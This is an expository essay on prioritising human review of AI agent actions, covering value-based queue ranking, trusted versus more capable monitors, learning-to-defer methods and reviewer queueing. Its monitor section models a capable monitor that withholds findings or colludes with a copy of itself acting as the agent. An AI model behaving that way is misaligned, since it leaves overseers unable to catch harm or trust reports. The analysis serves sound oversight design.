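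Valuable cases go first, even when the reviewer hopes to read them all, because she may not reach the end of the queue. *A new perspective on classification* (Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues, 2022) proves that descending order of value is optimal when staff time is uncertain and every case takes equally long. Suppose the reviewer is certain to reach the first place in the queue and has a 50% chance of reaching the last. With a $1,000 case first and a $200 case last, the expected benefit is $1,000 + $100 = $1,100. Swapping them reduces it to $200 + $500 = $700. The same argument works for any pair of cases, so no other order can have a higher expected benefit.

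Dividing by minutes extends the idea to cases of different lengths, but the resulting ranking is not always optimal. If the reviewer had 40 minutes and followed the ranking, she would read the permissions change and the refund, leaving too little time for the billing code. She would do better to read the permissions change and the billing code, which together fill the 40 minutes and avert an expected loss of $4,400. Such mistakes matter at the end of a shift but have little effect over a full day of 600 minutes, because no single case takes up much of the time.

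Vanderschueren and colleagues also criticise the usual way companies train the models that produce the probabilities, which rewards accuracy equally on all cases, including thousands that no one will ever review. They instead trained models to get the top of the list right, giving more weight to positions that staff were likely to reach, and report higher expected profit across several business applications. To do the same, the invented company would need many past cases with known outcomes, but harmful actions by its agents are rare.

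The formula requires the probability that an action is harmful, and a suspicion score usually isn't a probability. If the company ranks by score alone, it only needs the order to be right, so a score of 85 only has to mean "more suspicious than 84". If it multiplies by dollars, it also has to know how often actions scoring 85 turn out to be harmful, which could easily be 6% or less at the company's base rate. It can estimate this by grouping reviewed cases by score and calculating the share that were harmful in each group, though it will have few reviewed cases with low scores.

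Severity is even harder to estimate. If the permissions change could do only $50,000 of damage, its value would fall from $200 a minute to $100, and the refund would rank above it. Uetz and colleagues left the importance of particular machines and users out of their rankings because such ratings are largely subjective and could bias a test. They also assumed that all alerts take equally long to read because they knew of no accepted way to predict the time. But ranking by probability alone amounts to assuming that a wrong refund and a leaked database are equally bad. Rough bands for severity, such as $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, would correct the largest errors.

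I doubt anyone has tested this formula on AI agents yet, and Turan lists escalation by expected benefit of review as future work. Jarmak would base the decision on similar considerations, including consequence, reversibility, novelty and disagreement among monitors, and warns against combining them into a single unexplained score. The reviewer of the permissions change should see that it is in the queue because of the damage it could do. If she sees only a high rank, she may take it as evidence that the agent did something wrong.

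### A trusted monitor or a more capable one

All of these rankings depend on scores from a monitor that is trying to find harm. The company's trusted monitor, last year's smaller model, catches 60% of harmful actions. The company could instead use a newer, more capable model, which would catch 85% with about the same number of flags. But it is less sure that this model would report what it finds, particularly if the model is a copy of the agent it checks.

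As a first approximation, suppose that the capable monitor either cooperates fully or catches nothing, and let *u* be the chance that it doesn't cooperate. Its expected detection rate is 0.85 × (1 − *u*), so it beats the trusted monitor when

0.85 × (1 − *u*) > 0.60, or *u* < 1 − 0.60/0.85 ≈ 29%.

Few companies would use a monitor they thought had close to a 29% chance of working against them, so the calculation seems to favour the capable model comfortably. But the margin depends on the gap between the two monitors' catch rates. If a better trusted monitor caught 75%, the break-even point would fall to about 12%.

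The average is a weak guide because it describes a result the company will never see. With *u* at 20%, the capable monitor's expected catch is 6.8 harmful actions a day, but the actual catch is either 8.5 a day or none. Using the monitor for longer doesn't even this out, because the same model makes the judgment every day. Over 250 working days, the company would miss either about 375 harmful actions or all 2,500. If it missed them all, its queue would contain only false alarms, as it would if its agents were behaving well, though a random audit could reveal the difference.

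The calculation also treats the monitor's cooperation as unrelated to how dangerous the agents are. If the monitor and the agent are the same model, whatever made one withhold its findings might well make the other cause deliberate harm, which could be worse than accidental harm. Suppose that each harmful action does ten times as much damage when the capable monitor isn't cooperating, and that the trusted monitor still catches 60%. If each of these more damaging actions counts as ten ordinary ones, the capable monitor's expected catch is still 8.5 × (1 − *u*), and the trusted monitor's is 6 × (1 − *u*) + 60 × *u*. The two are equal when *u* is 4%, down from the earlier break-even point of 29%.

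Even that comparison may overstate how well the trusted monitor performs, since it might catch less than 60% of deliberate harm. Nobody has a good way to estimate *u* either. There is no long record of similar monitors that did and didn't cooperate, and a model's good behaviour in tests is limited evidence about what it would do outside them. A company that can't tell whether *u* is 1% or 10% can't settle the question with this formula, but it can compare how bad each mistake would be. Wrongly relying only on the capable monitor would be worse, because the review process would find nothing while appearing to work.

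### Using both monitors

The company can run both monitors and send an action to a person if either one flags it. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.40 × 0.15 = 6% of harmful actions, so together they catch 94%. If the capable monitor doesn't cooperate, the trusted one still catches 60%.

If the company reviewed only actions that both monitors flagged, it would have very few false alarms, but it would catch 0.60 × 0.85 = 51% of the harm if the capable monitor cooperated and none if it didn't. Averaging the two scores has a milder form of this weakness, because a low score from the capable monitor could keep a suspicious action out of the top 100. To avoid this, the company has to ensure that neither monitor can remove an action that the other has selected for review.

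Two lists of 100 make up to 200 cases, twice the budget. The company could review the top 50 from each, but how well this works depends on how strongly the harmful actions cluster at the top of each list. Suppose first that they cluster well, with five of the ten harmful actions in the trusted monitor's top 50 and seven in the capable monitor's. If the monitors' misses are independent, the reviewers would find 1 − 0.50 × 0.30 = 85% of the harmful actions, or 8.5 a day. That is the same as the capable monitor's result on its own, and the company would still find five a day if that monitor failed to cooperate. The split gives a higher expected catch than the trusted monitor alone, which finds six a day, unless *u* exceeds about 71%.

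If the harmful actions are instead spread evenly through each list, the top 50 contain only half of them, an average of three in one list and 4.25 in the other. Reviewing both sets would find about six harmful actions a day if the capable monitor cooperates and three if it doesn't. Adding that monitor would therefore gain the company nothing in the first case and halve the number of harmful actions it finds in the second. The company should find out how its monitors rank known harmful actions before it divides the review budget.

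The other assumption, that the monitors miss different things, is doubtful for AI models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Two monitors could miss the same things even if both cooperate.

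A weaker monitor may have an advantage because its errors may overlap less with a stronger model's. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI models to judge which of two answers was better and compared their errors with trusted labels. A correlation of 0 means that two judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always coincide. The correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.07 between a leading model and a smaller, openly available one. The researchers converted these correlations into an effective number of independent judges, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the average correlation among *n* judges. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges, and adding five small models raised this to 3.83.

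These correlations noticeably change the invented company's combined detection rate. For miss rates of 40% and 15%, the chance that both monitors miss a harmful action is 0.06 + 0.175*r*. If *r* is 0.07, the pair catches 93% of harmful actions, close to the result for independent monitors. If *r* is 0.42, the pair catches 87%, hardly better than the capable monitor's 85% alone. Judging answers is a different task from spotting harmful actions, so the company would have to measure the correlation on its own cases.

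Using a different kind of model doesn't guarantee different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision-making models and found that the two kinds still shared many errors. Passing cases from one kind to the other brought only small gains.

More independence among judges didn't always produce better verdicts in Hossain and colleagues' tests. A majority vote of three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a vote of all eleven models, large and small. Weak judges can outvote strong ones. The company's rule of reviewing anything that either monitor flags avoids that problem, because the trusted monitor can add cases but can't overrule the capable one. However, each of the trusted monitor's false alarms takes up a place in the queue and six minutes of review.

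## Learning to defer: routing when the AI's errors are accidental

The invented company's rankings so far depend on how likely an action is to be harmful. Learning to defer instead compares how likely the AI and a human are to be wrong about the same case. Researchers developed the method for work such as reading X-rays and moderating posts, where each case has a right answer and the AI's errors are accidental.

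For example, suppose the company also uses an AI model to sort its receipts into expense categories, and can pass any receipt to a bookkeeper instead. Either the model or the bookkeeper decides each receipt's category, and nobody checks the result.

### The deferral loss and its best rule

A deferral system consists of a classifier, which gives the AI's answer, and a rejector, which decides who answers. For one receipt, let *r* be 0 if the AI answers and 1 if the bookkeeper does. Let *A* be 1 if the AI's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *H* be the same for the bookkeeper's answer. The *deferral loss* is

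(1 − *r*) × *A* + *r* × (*H* + *c*),

where *c* is a fee for the bookkeeper's time. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out the loss in this form, with the fee as an option. The fee is in units of errors. If a misfiled receipt costs $50 to sort out and a minute of the bookkeeper's time costs $1, then *c* is 1/50, or 0.02.

To find the best rule, take one kind of receipt at a time. Suppose that on receipts like this one the AI is right with probability *a* and the bookkeeper with probability *h*. If the AI answers, the expected loss is 1 − *a*. If the bookkeeper answers, it is 1 − *h* + *c*. The system's total loss is the average over all receipts, and the choice for one receipt doesn't affect the others, at least while the bookkeeper has time for all of them. So the best rule takes the smaller number each time, and defers when

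1 − *a* > 1 − *h* + *c*, or *h* − *a* > *c*.

Here is the rule applied to three receipts with a fee of 0.02.

| AI right | Human right | Loss if the AI answers | Loss if the human answers, with fee | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 95% | 0.08 | 0.07 | Defer |
| 97% | 98% | 0.03 | 0.04 | Keep |
| 60% | 58% | 0.40 | 0.44 | Keep |

The bookkeeper beats the AI on the second receipt by only one point, which is less than the fee. The third receipt may be too faded for anyone to read. The AI is very unsure of it, but the bookkeeper would do slightly worse and would also charge the fee.

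The rule grew out of work by C. K. Chow, who in 1957 and 1970 analysed recognition systems that could decline to answer (Mao, 2025, *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*). Declining carried a fixed penalty, so the best system declined whenever its chance of error was higher than that penalty. A fixed penalty assumes that whoever takes the rejected cases does equally well on all of them. With a penalty of 0.10, Chow's system would answer whenever it was at least 90% sure, so it would keep the first two receipts and hand over the third. Its total loss would be 0.08 + 0.03 + 0.44 = 0.55, compared with 0.50 under the best rule. In this example, sending the human whatever the AI is unsure about is worse than having the AI answer all three, which gives a loss of 0.51.

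The best rule also works when some errors are worse than others. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, state it for any measure of loss, and still call it Chow's rule: defer when the AI's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the fee. Suppose that approving a fake receipt counts as 1 and querying a genuine one as 0.1. The AI approves a receipt that has a 5% chance of being fake, so its expected loss is 0.05. The bookkeeper spots 80% of fakes and wrongly queries 10% of genuine receipts, so her expected loss is

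0.05 × 0.20 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.0195.

The difference is about 0.03, which is more than the fee, so the company should defer. If it had counted all errors equally, it would have left the receipt to the AI, because the AI is right 95% of the time on such receipts and the bookkeeper only 89.5%.

This weighting is essential for harmful actions. A monitor that called all 10,000 of the company's daily actions harmless would be right 99.9% of the time. With equal weights and a fee of 0.02, the company should send an action to review only if its chance of being harmful exceeds 2%, even if the reviewer is perfect. If a missed harmful action counts 100 times as much as an ordinary error, the cut-off falls to 0.02%. This rule is the earlier test for holding an action, *p* × *L* > *c*, in different units.

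### Training the rule with a surrogate loss

The company doesn't know *a* and *h* for each kind of receipt, so it has to learn a rule from past receipts for which it has both the right category and the bookkeeper's answer.

Engineers can't train a neural network to minimise the deferral loss directly. Training makes many small changes to the network's parameters, each in the direction that reduces the loss. But the deferral loss counts errors, and a small change usually leaves every answer and every deferral as it was. The count stays the same until a decision flips, then jumps, so engineers can't use it to find the direction of the next change. They therefore train the network on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth substitute that changes with every small change in the parameters. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it fully also produces the best rule for the original loss.

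Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more category. With ten expense categories, the network produces eleven scores. The *softmax* function turns these into positive shares that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. Let *q* be the share of the right category and *d* the share of deferral. The loss on one receipt is

−log *q* − *s* × log *d*,

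where *s* is 1 if the human answered correctly and 0 otherwise. The first term falls as the right category's share grows. The second term, which counts only when the human was right, falls as deferral's share grows. After training, the system defers if deferral has the highest score.

Averaging the loss over many similar receipts shows why this works. Suppose 92% of them belong under "travel", the AI's answer, and the bookkeeper is right on 95%. The average loss is lowest when the shares are proportional to these frequencies. The categories' frequencies add up to 1 and the bookkeeper's accuracy adds 0.95, so "travel" gets 0.92/1.95 = 0.472 and deferral gets 0.95/1.95 = 0.487. Deferral has the larger share, so the system defers. By the same calculation, it defers whenever *h* exceeds *a*. A more general version of the loss allows for a fee, in which case the comparison is between 0.95 and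 0.92 + 0.02.

Mozannar and Sontag show that training the classifier by itself, then comparing its estimated chance of being right with the human's, can perform very badly when the model is too small to learn everything, because it may use its limited capacity on cases that the human would handle anyway. Suppose that 60% of receipts are hotel bills, which the bookkeeper always gets right, and 40% are taxi receipts, which she often gets wrong. A small model might reach 70% accuracy on both kinds, or 95% on taxi receipts alone. If the company trains it on everything and then sends the hotel bills to the bookkeeper, the system is right on 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 88% of receipts. If the company trains the classifier and the rejector together, the classifier can specialise in taxi receipts, and the system is right on 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.95 = 98%.

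Two years later, Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found a weakness in the softmax form. At the minimum of the training loss, the human's accuracy equals *d*/(1 − *d*), which for the receipts above is 0.487/0.513 = 95%. But nothing in training keeps *d* below one half, and if it reaches 0.6, the implied accuracy is 150%. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five categories and 20% on the other five. The implied accuracy exceeded 100% on 3,940 of the 10,000 test images.

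Their *one-versus-all* surrogate replaces the competition for shares with separate yes-or-no questions. There is one for each category, such as whether the receipt is for travel, and one for whether the human will be right. If *g* is the network's score for a question, the loss adds

log(1 + exp(−*g*)) if the true answer is yes, and log(1 + exp(*g*)) if it is no.

The estimate of the human's accuracy is then 1/(1 + exp(−*g*)), which always lies between 0 and 1. This surrogate is also consistent, but its estimates for the categories no longer have to add up to 1.

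In the same test, the new surrogate's estimates of the expert's accuracy were off by an average of 3.01 points. The softmax form's were off by 7.58 points, even after the researchers capped impossible values at 100%. An error of three points, or 0.03, is still larger than the fee of 0.02 and could easily reverse the decision on the first receipt in the table. But keeping that receipt instead of deferring it would add only 0.01 to the expected loss, because a small error can reverse a decision only when the two options have nearly the same expected loss.

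### Stronger guarantees and more experts

Consistency is a guarantee about searching over every possible rule, but engineers search only a limited family, such as neural networks of a certain size. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) work with two stronger properties. The first, *realizable consistency*, applies to tasks in which some rule in the family makes no errors. It requires that minimising the surrogate within the family also leads to a rule with no errors, and the softmax and one-versus-all surrogates both lack it. The second is a bound on how much worse a rule can be than the best one in its family when training stops short of the surrogate's minimum.

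Mao and colleagues devised surrogates with realizable consistency for systems that choose among several experts, and proved bounds for some of these surrogates. Few real tasks allow a rule with no errors, since in every case the AI or at least one expert would have to be right. But a surrogate that can miss a perfect rule when one exists is hard to trust on messier tasks.

With several experts, the best rule is still for the company to choose the option with the lowest expected loss plus fee, whether that is the AI or one of the experts. If the AI has an 80% chance of being right, a bookkeeper has an 85% chance with a fee of 0.02, and a tax specialist has a 97% chance with a fee of 0.08, the totals are 0.20, 0.17 and 0.11, so the receipt should go to the specialist.

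Training such a system is harder. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the softmax form gains a deferral option for every expert, each expert who is right adds a term to the loss. A case that six of eight experts get right therefore carries seven times its normal weight in training. Such cases tend to be easy, while the choice between the AI and an expert matters most on harder ones. An earlier fix credited only one correct expert per case, but it also pushed down the scores of the other experts who were right. In a simulation, a system trained that way never chose a rare specialist on cases that another expert could also answer correctly.

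Their alternative uses softmax for the categories, whose probabilities must add up to 1, and a separate yes-or-no estimate for each expert. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 or 32 simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped. The system was right on about 92% of images with each number of experts, compared with about 91% for a classifier working alone. One of the older surrogates fell from 86.0% with 8 experts to 78.3% with 32, so it did worse with experts than the classifier did without them. The new method's gain was small, though. When predicting forest type from map data, it raised accuracy from 92.9% to 93.4%, while an ideal choice among the five available experts would have beaten the best single expert by 9.8 points.

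Montreuil and colleagues also prove a bound for their surrogate. If the experts' terms carry enough weight, the system's deferral loss exceeds the best possible loss by at most 2.83 × √*u*, where *u* is how far the surrogate is above its minimum. When *u* is 0.01, the bound is 0.28, which is far too loose to settle decisions that depend on a fee of 0.02. To guarantee a loss within 0.02 of the best, training would have to reduce *u* to about 0.00005. Such bounds show that better training leads towards the right rule, but a company would still have to test how good its own rule is.

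### When the model is fixed

Most companies can't retrain the AI models they use, because a developer owns them or training costs too much. *Post-hoc* deferral leaves the model unchanged and trains only the rejector. The invented company could collect receipts that both the AI and the bookkeeper have answered, fit an estimate of each one's accuracy, and defer when the bookkeeper's estimated accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than the fee. If the bookkeeper's time became more expensive, the company could raise the fee without refitting the estimates. But it would lose the division of labour in the taxi example, since the classifier could no longer specialise.

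Soen and colleagues develop another way to learn the rejector. They define an ideal distribution of cases for the AI and another for the expert. Each gives more weight than the real distribution to cases that party handles well, but stays close to the real one. A case that is much more typical of the expert's ideal distribution than of the AI's goes to the expert. One version of the method produces exactly Chow's rule. The company could change the share of receipts it defers by moving a threshold, without retraining. In their tests, the method was competitive with existing ones and held up better when they corrupted the data in various ways.

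Even with a fixed model, collecting the experts' answers can take a lot of their time. The standard method needs every expert's answer on every training case. With three bookkeepers, 10,000 receipts and one minute per answer, that takes 500 hours. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of answers needed. For each case, its method picks one expert at random and consults that expert with a probability that depends on how much the rules still under consideration disagree. If they all agree, the company would learn little from the answer, so the method usually skips it. To avoid biasing the final sample, the method gives more weight to answers that had a low chance of being collected. The resulting systems matched the accuracy of the standard method with less than 40% of the expert answers, which would save the company more than 300 hours.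 The company would still need the right category for all 10,000 receipts.

Experts may also do better with more information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the rule so that it chooses both the expert and what to show them, with a fee for each source of information. Suppose the company wants to know whether a command fits what the user asked for. The user is right 93% of the time. A security analyst is right 90% of the time with the command alone and 98% with the session history, which carries a fee of 0.03. If the user and the analyst charge the same fee for a review, that fee doesn't affect the choice. The remaining losses are 0.07 for the user, 0.10 for the analyst without the history and 0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05 for the analyst with it. The rule therefore chooses the analyst with the history, although it would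 choose the user if the history weren't available.

### An expert who tires

All these methods treat a human's accuracy on a given kind of case as fixed, but accuracy can fall as people get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which the share of healthy mammograms correctly read as healthy fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

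Leaving the fee aside, suppose that the bookkeeper is right 95% of the time in the morning and 85% in the afternoon, while the AI is right 90% of the time all day. Her average matches the AI's, so a rule based on averages gives no reason to prefer either, and the system is right 90% of the time whichever it chooses. A rule that takes the time of day into account uses her in the morning and the AI in the afternoon, which raises accuracy to 92.5%.

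Mou and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10. They arranged the 50,000 training images into 1,000 sequences of 50 and simulated an expert whose accuracy changed over each sequence. They based the changes on the records of three real people who had labelled such images, one of whom became much less accurate after about the thirtieth step. They compared a standard deferral system, which did not use the order of the images, with a new one whose network used the position in the sequence and whether the expert's latest known answers were right. They also replayed 200 actual answers from each person.

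| Person | Accuracy, standard system | Accuracy, time-aware system | Gain with the person's actual answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% | 3.8 points |
| 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 1.8 points |
| 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% | 0.8 points |

The replay supports the simulation for the first two people. The gain for the third could be due to chance, because 200 answers are too few to measure such a small effect. Most of the improvement came from knowing when the expert usually declined. Withholding all information about the expert's past answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. That information was more useful when the expert's accuracy dropped in a way that had not occurred in training.

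On chest X-rays, the time-aware system raised the average AUROC from 0.792 to 0.836. The test used a simulated radiologist, and the researchers exaggerated the decline over the working week to make the methods easier to tell apart, so a hospital shouldn't expect a gain of the same size.

### What the method assumes

Learning to defer requires future cases to resemble past ones. If the company opens an office in Japan and receives receipts in Japanese, its estimates for both the AI and the bookkeeper will be out of date, and the rejector may leave the AI to handle receipts that neither estimate covers. A new version of the AI model causes a similar problem because the AI's record comes from a model the company no longer uses, although the bookkeeper's record still holds.

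The method also assumes that the company knows the expert's record, which takes a lot of data to establish when the expert and the AI are about equally accurate. On receipts like the first in the table, the bookkeeper's advantage is three points and the fee is two. To measure that advantage with a standard error of half a point, the company would need answers from both the bookkeeper and the AI on about 4,800 similar receipts, if their errors are independent. At a minute each, the bookkeeper would need 80 hours for one kind of receipt. Harmful actions are much harder to study, because there are only ten a day and the company may never learn about some of them.

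Once the system is running, it adds to this record unevenly. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) contrasts the usual approach of learning from a fixed set of labelled cases with learning from human answers that arrive late and only for the cases the system deferred. If the system stops sending the bookkeeper a certain kind of receipt because she used to get it wrong, it will collect no data showing that she has improved. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring a case now and then just to gather this information.

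The reviewer's accuracy may also depend on which cases the rule sends her. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that common deferral methods send people a disproportionate share of rare cases. In one chest X-ray dataset, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When three methods each deferred 10% of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the cases with a collapsed lung. Deferring more of the rare cases is sensible if the AI struggles with them, but it changes the mix of cases that people see.

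To test whether the mix matters, the researchers asked 226 online participants to classify 150 images of galaxies each as smooth or not smooth. When half of the images were smooth, participants classified 72% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 62% when 90% of the images were smooth. Participants who saw mostly non-smooth galaxies also did worse on the kind they saw most often. This may be because people expect a more even mix and start to doubt a long run of identical answers. The participants were not experts and received no feedback, so trained reviewers might do better. But the result suggests that a company should measure its reviewers on the mix of cases its rule will send them.

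Finally, the rule must not change the AI's errors. The 92% in the table has to hold after the company starts using the rule, including on the receipts it no longer sends to the bookkeeper. That is a safe assumption for a model that misreads faded ink, but not for a strategic system.

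## Deferral when reviewers are few and queues form

The basic rule defers a receipt to the bookkeeper whenever her advantage over the AI exceeds her fee. This only works if she can handle every receipt deferred to her. Once her day is full, each receipt she takes keeps another one out, so the company has to compare receipts with each other.

### The fee becomes a price

Suppose 1,000 receipts arrive in a day and the bookkeeper has time for 100. Her advantage, *h* − *a*, depends on the kind of receipt.

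| Receipts | Bookkeeper's advantage on each |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.20 |
| 80 | 0.10 |
| 200 | 0.03 |
| 660 | 0.01 |

At a fee of 0.02, the rule defers 340 receipts. The company can bring that number down by raising the fee. At 0.05 the rule defers 140, and above 0.10 it defers only 60. At exactly 0.10, it makes no difference who takes the 80 receipts with an advantage of 0.10, so the company can defer 40 of them and fill the bookkeeper's day. In general, the rule is now to defer when

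*h* − *a* > *c* + *λ*,

where *λ* is an extra charge that the company raises from zero until the deferrals fit the capacity. Here it is 0.08.

The company would pick the same 100 receipts if it ranked them by the bookkeeper's advantage. But the price also measures the value of one more review. If a misfiled receipt costs $50, a 101st review would save $5 on average and cost $1 for a minute of the bookkeeper's time, so the company should buy more of her time.

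The right penalty for sending a receipt to review changes from day to day. It should be lower if only 300 receipts arrive or a second bookkeeper comes in. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) argue in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that a constant penalty for each expert can't account for this, because people work different schedules and take days off. Their method applies the limits on each person's work only when it assigns cases, so a change of staffing doesn't require retraining.

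They also advise against training the classifier and the rejector together. In the earlier example, joint training produced a model that specialised in taxi receipts. If the bookkeeper is ill, that model has to process hotel bills, which it never learned to do.

### Several experts with different limits

The method, which Alves and colleagues call DeCCaF, first uses a classifier to estimate the AI's chance of being right on each case and a second model to estimate each expert's. The second model covers the whole team and takes the expert's identity as an input, so it can learn from past cases that only one person answered. Most companies have records of this kind.

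The company then enters its staffing in a *capacity matrix*, with a row for each batch of cases and a column for each expert. For three fraud analysts, Monday's row might be 40, 40, 20. If the second analyst is away on Tuesday, Tuesday's row would be 40, 0, 20.

Finally, a program assigns the whole batch at once. Let *p* be the estimated chance that a given decision-maker is right on a given case, and let *A* be 1 if the case goes to that decision-maker and 0 if it doesn't. The program chooses the assignments that maximise

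the sum of *p* × *A* over all cases and decision-makers,

with each case going to exactly one decision-maker and each expert receiving the number of cases in the matrix. The company can also treat that number as a maximum.

Assigning cases together can give a much better result than handling them in order. Suppose two analysts have room for one case each.

| | Analyst A right | Analyst B right |
|---|---|---|
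| Case 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Case 2 | 94% | 60% |

If the system sends case 1 to the better analyst, A, then case 2 has to go to B, and the expected number of right decisions is 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Sending case 1 to B and case 2 to A gives 0.90 + 0.94 = 1.84. Analyst A is better at both cases, but her advantage is much larger on case 2.

Alves and colleagues weight each past case in training by the cost of getting it wrong. In their main fraud tests, a missed fraud counted as 1 and a wrongly rejected customer as 0.057. But they don't carry the weighting through to the assignment step, where the published formula gives a ten-point improvement in the weighted estimate the same value on every application. An application with a 50% chance of being fraudulent has an average of 0.53 at stake, compared with 0.10 for one with a 5% chance, so the same improvement should count about five times as much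 for the first. Multiplying each estimate by the amount at stake would correct this.

The tests used a public dataset of one million synthetic bank-account applications modelled on real ones, and 1.1% of the synthetic applications were fraudulent. An alert model first flagged suspicious applications, at thresholds that wrongly flagged either 5% or 15% of the legitimate ones. The deferral system then divided the alerts between a classifier and nine simulated analysts, whose errors depended on the details of the application. The classifier and each analyst received about a tenth of the alerts.

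| Who decides on the alerts | Cost per 100 alerts, 5% threshold | Cost per 100 alerts, 15% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody: reject them all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random split among the ten | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Best decision-maker with room left | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.4 | 3.19 |

The researchers report that DeCCaF reduced cost by an average of 8.4% across six combinations of threshold and error costs. In five of the six, it was clearly better than sending each case to the best decision-maker with room. In the other, its estimates ranked the analysts' probabilities of being right no better than chance, and it did about as well as splitting the cases at random.

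These results don't show how much of the gain came from assigning the batch together. The competing method used a separate model for each analyst, so the two methods differed in their estimates as well as their assignments. The test also gave the classifier only a tenth of the alerts, although a classifier can handle any number. The test therefore measured how well the system divided work among people more than how well it decided when to involve them.

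### Waiting for a reviewer

A batch method needs the whole batch before it can assign anything, but actions that wait for approval arrive one by one.

Suppose the invented company has three reviewers on duty, each handling 12 cases an hour on average, and its monitor flags an average of 30 actions an hour. Together the reviewers can handle 36 cases an hour, but a queue still forms when several flags arrive at once or a hard case takes a reviewer longer than usual.

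The standard model of this situation, M/M/3, assumes that flags arrive at random, that review times also vary at random, and that three reviewers serve a single line. The mean wait in hours is

chance that a case has to wait / (hourly capacity − flags per hour).

At 30 flags an hour, the chance of waiting is 70%, so the mean wait is 0.70/(36 − 30) = 0.117 hours, or about 7 minutes.

| Flags per hour | Reviewers' time in use | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
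|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 67% | 44% | 2 minutes |
| 30 | 83% | 70% | 7 minutes |
| 33 | 92% | 85% | 17 minutes |
| 35 | 97% | 95% | 57 minutes |

Going from 30 flags an hour to 33 adds 10% to the work but more than doubles the wait. At 36 flags an hour or more, the queue keeps growing for as long as that rate continues. Adding a fourth reviewer cuts the wait at 33 flags an hour from 17 minutes to less than 2.

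The company therefore needs two thresholds for its monitor. For reviews at the end of the day, it can set the threshold so that flags fill all of the reviewers' time. For actions on hold, it has to leave some of that time unused to keep waits short. Real traffic would probably require more unused time than in the model, because agents often start work at the same hour and one fault can set off many flags at once.

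### When the wait is longer than the time to undo an action

Suppose the company can recall a payment for ten minutes after its agent sends it. If reviewers usually reach a flagged payment within two minutes, the agent can pay at once and let someone check afterwards. If they take 17 minutes, the check comes too late to recover the money, so the system should hold the payment until someone has reviewed it.

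*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a design for enforcing rules on AI agents as they run. It calls the time in which someone can still undo an action the action's *reversibility window*. If no reviewer can reach a case within that window, the system must treat the action as denied. Approving it instead would switch off human review whenever the reviewers were busy. In the worked example, an agent can't place an order of €50,000 or more until a manager approves it, and the system denies the order if nobody decides within ten minutes.

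Besanson compares the window with the mean wait, but many cases can miss the window even when the mean wait is shorter. At 30 flags an hour, the mean wait is 7 minutes, yet after ten minutes 26% of cases would still be waiting for a reviewer. Counting those still under review, 46% would have no decision. These percentages assume that overdue cases stay in the queue. If the system removed them, the others would wait less, but it would still deny many harmless actions just because the reviewers were busy.

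A company in this position can add reviewers or block the riskiest kinds of action outright. Besanson also suggests escalating earlier, but notes that a stricter trigger sends more cases to reviewers and lengthens the queue. Denying an action can also cause harm. A late order is usually a nuisance, but refusing to let an agent restart a failing server could do real damage. For actions like that, the company needs someone on call who can decide in time.

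### Charging for a place in the queue

The length of the queue also affects which cases are worth deferring. A case that the AI is 65% likely to get right may deserve a review when the queue is empty, but when seven cases are already waiting, adding it would delay every case behind it. The October 2026 paper *To Defer or Not to Defer?* uses an algorithm called KL-PBD to account for this delay in the deferral rule.

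In its model, time passes in rounds, and at most one case arrives in each. The AI gives an answer and a confidence level. To get that level, engineers can ask a language model the same question 20 times and count how many of the answers agree. The system then accepts the answer or puts the case in a queue for an expert. Let *e* be the cost of a wrong answer and *a* the AI's accuracy at that confidence level. The best rule is to defer when

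*e* × (1 − *a*) > *M*,

where *M* is the marginal cost of one more queued case. It includes the review fee and the expected rise in all later costs, because the new case takes time that the expert could spend on others.

Late in the day, when no more cases will arrive, *M* has a simple form. Let *c* be the review fee, *w* the charge for keeping a case waiting for one round, *n* the number of cases already in the queue, and *μ* the chance that the expert finishes a case in a given round. A new case leaves the queue after (*n* + 1)/*μ* rounds on average and pays nothing for the round in which it arrives, so

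*M* = *c* + *w* × ((*n* + 1)/*μ* − 1).

In their main tests, the researchers set *e* to 1, *c* to 0.25, *w* to 0.03 and *μ* to 0.35, and allowed at most eight cases in the queue. These values give the following cut-offs.

| Cases already waiting | Marginal cost of one more | Defer if the AI's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

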